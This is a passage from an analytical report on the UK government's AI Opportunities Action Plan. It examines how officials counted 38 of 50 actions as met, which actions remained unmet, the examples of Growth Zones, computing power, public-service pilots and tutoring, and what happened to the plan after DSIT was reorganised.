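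Old systems, poor data and scarce skills therefore cannot explain why DSIT ran no trials under the OpenAI memorandum. They might have prevented an ambitious project, such as an agent that handles court cases or benefit claims. But a small trial of ChatGPT for drafting and research would have needed little more than the Copilot trial did, and the Ministry of Justice had run one.

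## How the government counted 38 of 50 actions as met

Liz Kendall said in a speech on 28 January 2026 that the government had completed three-quarters of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The next day, the government wrote in its progress report that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", or 76%. This figure came from a separate exercise and was more than seven weeks old when UKTN reported the lack of OpenAI trials.

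### Who set the actions and who marked them

Matt Clifford wrote the 50 actions as recommendations to ministers. The UK government published them on 13 January 2025, along with a reply to each that gave a commitment and a date. It agreed with 47 and partially agreed with two, one on a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI and the other on using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. In reply to the remaining one, on reforming copyright law, it said only that it had launched a consultation. Feryal Clark slightly overstated this when she told MPs in July 2025 that the government had "accepted all of its 50 recommendations".

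DSIT set up an AI Opportunities Unit to report on progress to the Technology Secretary. The public can follow each action on an online dashboard built by the data science team at Number 10, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* The government wrote the commitments, carried them out and assessed its own progress, and nobody outside it appears to check those assessments.

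Each action adds 2% to the total, whatever its size. Clifford's call to expand public computing power at least twentyfold counts the same as his advice to "procure smartly" from the AI industry. The government responded to that advice by saying that DSIT "will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem".

Some work also counts more than once. Action 31 was to appoint an AI lead for each of the government's "missions", its main policy goals, and action 45 was to create an online AI Knowledge Hub. Both appear again among the five "quick wins" that DSIT promised under action 46. For five of the six infrastructure actions, the government's reply referred to the same planned long-term strategy for computing power. DSIT could make substantial progress on all five commitments by publishing that strategy.

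### What "met" means

DSIT did not define "met" in the progress report. It reported having met "our commitments against" 38 actions, meaning what the government had promised in January 2025, which was often less than Clifford had asked for. Kendall dropped this distinction in her foreword, writing "We have now met 38 of the 50 actions".

The difference matters most for data. Clifford wanted the government to identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers, pay for new ones and build the infrastructure to collect them, among other things. The government replied to six of his seven data actions by saying that DSIT would "explore" how to take them forward and publish details later. In February 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers that the government had delivered six of the seven, so it must have counted at least five of the actions that DSIT had promised only to explore.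 Yet DSIT wrote in the progress report that it had "begun to unlock" public datasets, which sounds like work in progress.

On AI in government, six more commitments were only to "explore" or "scope" something. For example, Clifford asked for a faster way to buy AI for pilots, and DSIT agreed to "scope and understand options", a commitment that an internal paper could satisfy.

The government was stricter with itself on Action 24, which was to reform the rules on text and data mining (copying large amounts of material so that software can learn from it) and make them at least as competitive as the EU's. The government's only reply was that it had launched a consultation, so it could have counted this commitment as met before the plan was published. Instead the dashboard lists the reform as yet to begin, according to the law firm CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). For this action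 at least, officials seem to have judged themselves against what Clifford wanted.

The government sometimes promised more than Clifford asked for. Action 23 asked it to keep supporting and expanding the AI Security Institute, and DSIT reported that the institute had received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review. In its reply, the government had also said it would consult on legislation for the most powerful AI models and intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. In May 2026 an MP was still asking ministers, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" If DSIT counts action 23 as met, it is judging progress by Clifford's wording, although it seems to have used the government's own wording on data.

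The 38 is therefore best read as the number of actions on which officials thought they had done enough. They do not seem to have applied the same test to every action.

### The twelve unmet actions

DSIT did not list the twelve unmet actions in the progress report. Ministers and commentators have identified only some of them, so their distribution is known only roughly.

| Part of the plan | Actions | Not met | Known or likely examples |
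|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | 1 | Possibly the British media collection |
| Regulation, safety and assurance | 8 | About 4 | Text and data mining reform; regulatory sandboxes |
| Everything else | 35 | About 7 | Probably scaling pilots and helping small firms adopt AI |

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported that the government had met only half of its actions on regulation. The government was still working with regulators on sandboxes, which let companies try products under supervision when existing rules would otherwise get in the way. The largest, the AI Growth Lab, had reached only a call for evidence. DSIT also wrote that regulators "will publish a plan" for enabling AI and begin annual reports, so the action on annual reporting was probably unfinished too.

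It is unclear whether the government counted the media collection as met. It had created a marketplace where museums and archives can license digitised material, but in January this was still a pilot with 12 institutions.

The seven in the last row are the remainder. The trade association techUK wrote in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026) that many of the actions "most closely tied to real-world impact" were still in progress. It named the national scaling of AI pilots, everyday use in public services, support for small and medium-sized businesses, and regulatory uncertainty.

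If these accounts are right, about half of the regulation actions were unmet, compared with about a fifth of the others. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* (Hersey, 2026) also concluded that regulation had progressed least. One reason may be that ministers can publish a strategy themselves but have to rely on regulators to change their own working practices. In its reply to Clifford, the government promised guidance to regulators only where legislation "requires/allows" it.

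Influence Online's *January AI policy update* (2026) reported that the dashboard showed 76% of the plan delivered and the other 24%, or twelve actions, in progress. The 24% figure is too high if one of those twelve actions had not begun.

Some of the twelve unmet actions were not yet due. The government had given eight of the 50 actions dates after January 2026, including spring 2026 for a headhunting team to recruit top AI talent and autumn 2027 for university courses. Even if all eight were among the twelve, at least four unmet actions were past their dates. For many actions, though, the date was only for an update.

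### Four examples

The first three examples below come from the 50 actions. Ministers featured the fourth, AI tutoring, prominently in the progress report, although it is not one of the 50.

| | What Clifford asked for | What the government committed to | Reported status, January 2026 | Result by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zones (action 4) | Establish zones to speed up the building of AI data centres | A first zone at Culham, if it could agree a partnership; a process for choosing others | Notable progress on designation | Five zones designated, with "delivery" still to come |
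| Public computing power (action 2) | At least 20 times more by 2030, starting within six months | A strategy, and a start on a new supercomputer | Notable progress on planning | 21 exaflops of a planned 420 |
| Scaling pilots (action 39) | A service to expand successful pilots, with senior support and central funding | To "scope the development" of such a service | Scaling still in progress | A few tools spreading, at very different speeds |
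| AI tutoring | No action | No commitment | No status of its own | Trials announced, with tenders due by March |

The statuses for the first three come from techUK's summary of the dashboard, which describes areas of work but does not give each action's exact status.

#### AI Growth Zones

By January 2026 the government had designated zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire. Designation satisfies Clifford's request to "establish" zones, but does not achieve his purpose of getting data centres built sooner.

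Kendall wrote in her foreword that the zones were already "building the data centre capacity" for growth. A few pages later, DSIT listed bringing them "from designation to delivery" among the tasks still to do, and said it had set up a unit to arrange power, planning and customers. The second description is more believable, because the progress report gave no figure for capacity built in any zone, including Culham, where the government had envisaged a data centre starting at 100 megawatts and growing to 500.

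DSIT also credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. These figures are presumably mostly pledges and forecasts, since the data centres have not been built yet. The North East remained a designated zone after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the planned data centre project, in April, so the number of zones does not show whether pledged investment is going ahead.

#### Public computing power

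In an infographic, the UK government reported that AI computing capacity had grown from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, which is 5% of the 2030 target of 420. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

The target is exactly 20 times 21 exaflops, so the government appears to be counting the promised twentyfold expansion from the 2025 level. On that basis, the tenfold rise doesn't count towards the target, and almost all of the expansion lies ahead. The government deserves some credit for this, because a target of 20 times the 2024 level would have been only 40 exaflops, and the government could have announced that it was halfway there.

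Much of the rise seems to come from Isambard-AI, the supercomputer in Bristol, which DSIT highlighted as progress on this action. But in January 2025 the government expected researchers to start using it within months, so the machine was well under way before Clifford's plan came out.

Capacity grows in large steps as new machines are switched on, so having only five per cent of the target does not mean that the programme is failing. The government planned a sixfold expansion at Cambridge by spring 2026 and a £750 million national supercomputer in Edinburgh. To get from 21 to 420 exaflops in five years, capacity would have to grow by about 80% a year on average, which is steep but possible if the £2 billion committed to it buys enough chips. If DSIT counts the action as met, "met" can only mean that the government has a plan and has started on it.

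#### Piloting and scaling AI in public services

The NHS provides the best evidence of AI in wide use. DSIT reported that AI now helps to read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. This shows that hospitals are using the technology, but not how many patients got a faster or more accurate diagnosis.

Other tools were at earlier stages:

- Minute, which writes up meetings, supported 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities. That is about 45 per authority, closer to a large pilot than to national use.
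- Extract, which turns planning documents into data, was due to reach all councils by spring 2026.
- A tool to help planners decide applications had reached the tender stage, with regional trials due by May 2026 and national use from 2027.

In its January 2025 reply, the government promised to prioritise scaling successful pilots "such as Caddy", the chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers. It shut Caddy and other tools in spring 2026. A government should be free to drop a tool that no longer seems worth the money, but a count of actions met in January would not reflect the closure unless someone updated it.

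Outsiders also can't easily check how far scaling has gone. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, Ian Murray told MPs in February 2026 that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" to count every AI tool in use across government. He said work on the Action Plan was improving this.

Work on the framework for buying AI also continued after the January progress report. The government had promised the framework for summer 2025, and in the report DSIT pointed to its new AI Commercial Strategy. In May, however, DSIT delayed the related framework that MPs had asked for, moving it to September, according to Beyond the Vote.

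#### AI tutoring trials

The progress report describes the status of the tutoring trials in three different ways. Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, wrote in his foreword that the government had "announced" them. Kendall wrote in hers that "we have launched world-leading trials of AI tutoring in schools". In the main text, DSIT said it would launch tenders and partnership work by March 2026 to develop the tools and test them in schools.

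Starmer's version is the accurate one. In January the trial's organisers had yet to invite bids, so no pupils were taking part. The tools might eventually give one-to-one tutoring to up to 450,000 children on free school meals in years 9 to 11, but that was still an ambition.

Tutoring is not one of the 50 actions, so it did not inflate the 38. But ministers used words like "launched" loosely when describing it in the document that contains the count, which is a reason to check similar claims there.

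### Whether the count depended on OpenAI

None of the 50 actions names OpenAI or requires a trial with a particular company. Clifford's plan came out six months before DSIT signed the memorandum.

Action 33 is the closest match to the OpenAI memorandum. It calls for "2-way partnerships" with AI companies, so that officials hear about new technology early and companies learn what the public sector wants. The government promised to "explore" such partnerships and to give an update in summer 2025. The memorandum with Anthropic also fits that description, and Clark cited it as progress on the plan four days before DSIT published the OpenAI agreement, so DSIT could have marked action 33 as met without OpenAI.

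The memorandum also covers Growth Zones and work with the AI Security Institute, which have their own actions. But the government could designate zones without OpenAI's help, and the institute was already testing OpenAI's models before the memorandum.

DSIT could meet 38 of the 50 commitments without running any trials under the OpenAI memorandum, because none of the commitments was to run one. A successful pilot with OpenAI would probably not have changed the count. The 76% figure is the share of commitments met and does not measure how much of the planned AI is in use.

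### The case for the figure and the case against it

techUK, whose members include many technology companies, welcomed the update. It called the zones, the skills programmes and the new Sovereign AI Unit "important building blocks". That is a fair defence of many of the 38. The government cannot invest in British AI companies before it has a team to choose them, for example, and a year is a short time in which to set one up. techUK also warned that the plan's success would increasingly depend on whether organisations use AI at scale, and less on "the number of actions launched or completed on paper".

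Ministers also point to the plan's openness. Narayan told the Commons on 20 May 2026 that the government had "built in a public dashboard" so that people could follow the plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). This argument has some merit, because critics drew on the dashboard for their complaints about regulation, and many government plans have nothing like it.

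In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argues that dashboards record money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, but not whether the country's economic growth is changing. He thinks British firms hold back from AI because of unclear liability, weak assurance and fragmented data, so training more people will not help much while those problems remain.

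Li is right about what the dashboard counts, but one year is too soon to judge the policy by growth. Even an excellent AI policy's effects would be hard to detect in national statistics that soon, and harder to separate from everything else affecting the economy. The government could measure intermediate results, such as the megawatts of data centre capacity running in each zone, or the number of councils using Extract and how often they have to correct it.

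His point about regulation is stronger because it fits the pattern among the unmet actions. If uncertainty about the rules deters businesses, the government had made the least progress on the part of the plan that might matter most to them. Influence Online cited government research showing that only one in six firms used AI.

The law firm Lewis Silkin graded the year "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus". It also wrote that the previous year's commitments had not included more robust AI legislation. That is generous to the government, which had promised to consult on a law for the most powerful models.

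### The plan since January 2026

The government does not appear to have announced a higher count since. In May, Narayan told MPs that "75% of it has been delivered", which is the January figure rounded down. He may have been quoting from memory, but a minister defending the plan would have had good reason to mention a higher figure.

Burnham's government then broke up DSIT, which had run the plan. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the Incubator for AI went to the culture department, while AI adoption and preparedness went to the business department. Ball warns that the reorganisation may spread AI policy so thinly "that no one is able to grasp it". A consultant who works with the government told him they had given up on getting any work done before September or October.

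The reorganisation makes the count harder to maintain. The actions on public services, business adoption and AI safety now belong to different departments, and it is unclear who decides when one is met. The Cabinet Office did not mention the Action Plan when it announced the AI Taskforce in July, but Burnham's ministers do not seem to have formally replaced or abandoned the plan. The OECD's register of AI policies listed it as "Active" on 30 July 2026, but named DSIT as the organisation responsible.

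Work on individual actions has continued. Clifford had asked for "AI Sector Champions" to write adoption plans for important industries, and the Cabinet Office published *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) in June and updated them in November. In October the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Both sums extend work that Clifford recommended.

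Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models at a planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for ways to detect biological threats. This contribution is more concrete than anything in OpenAI's memorandum, but it is not a trial in a public service, and the lab was not among Clifford's 50 actions.
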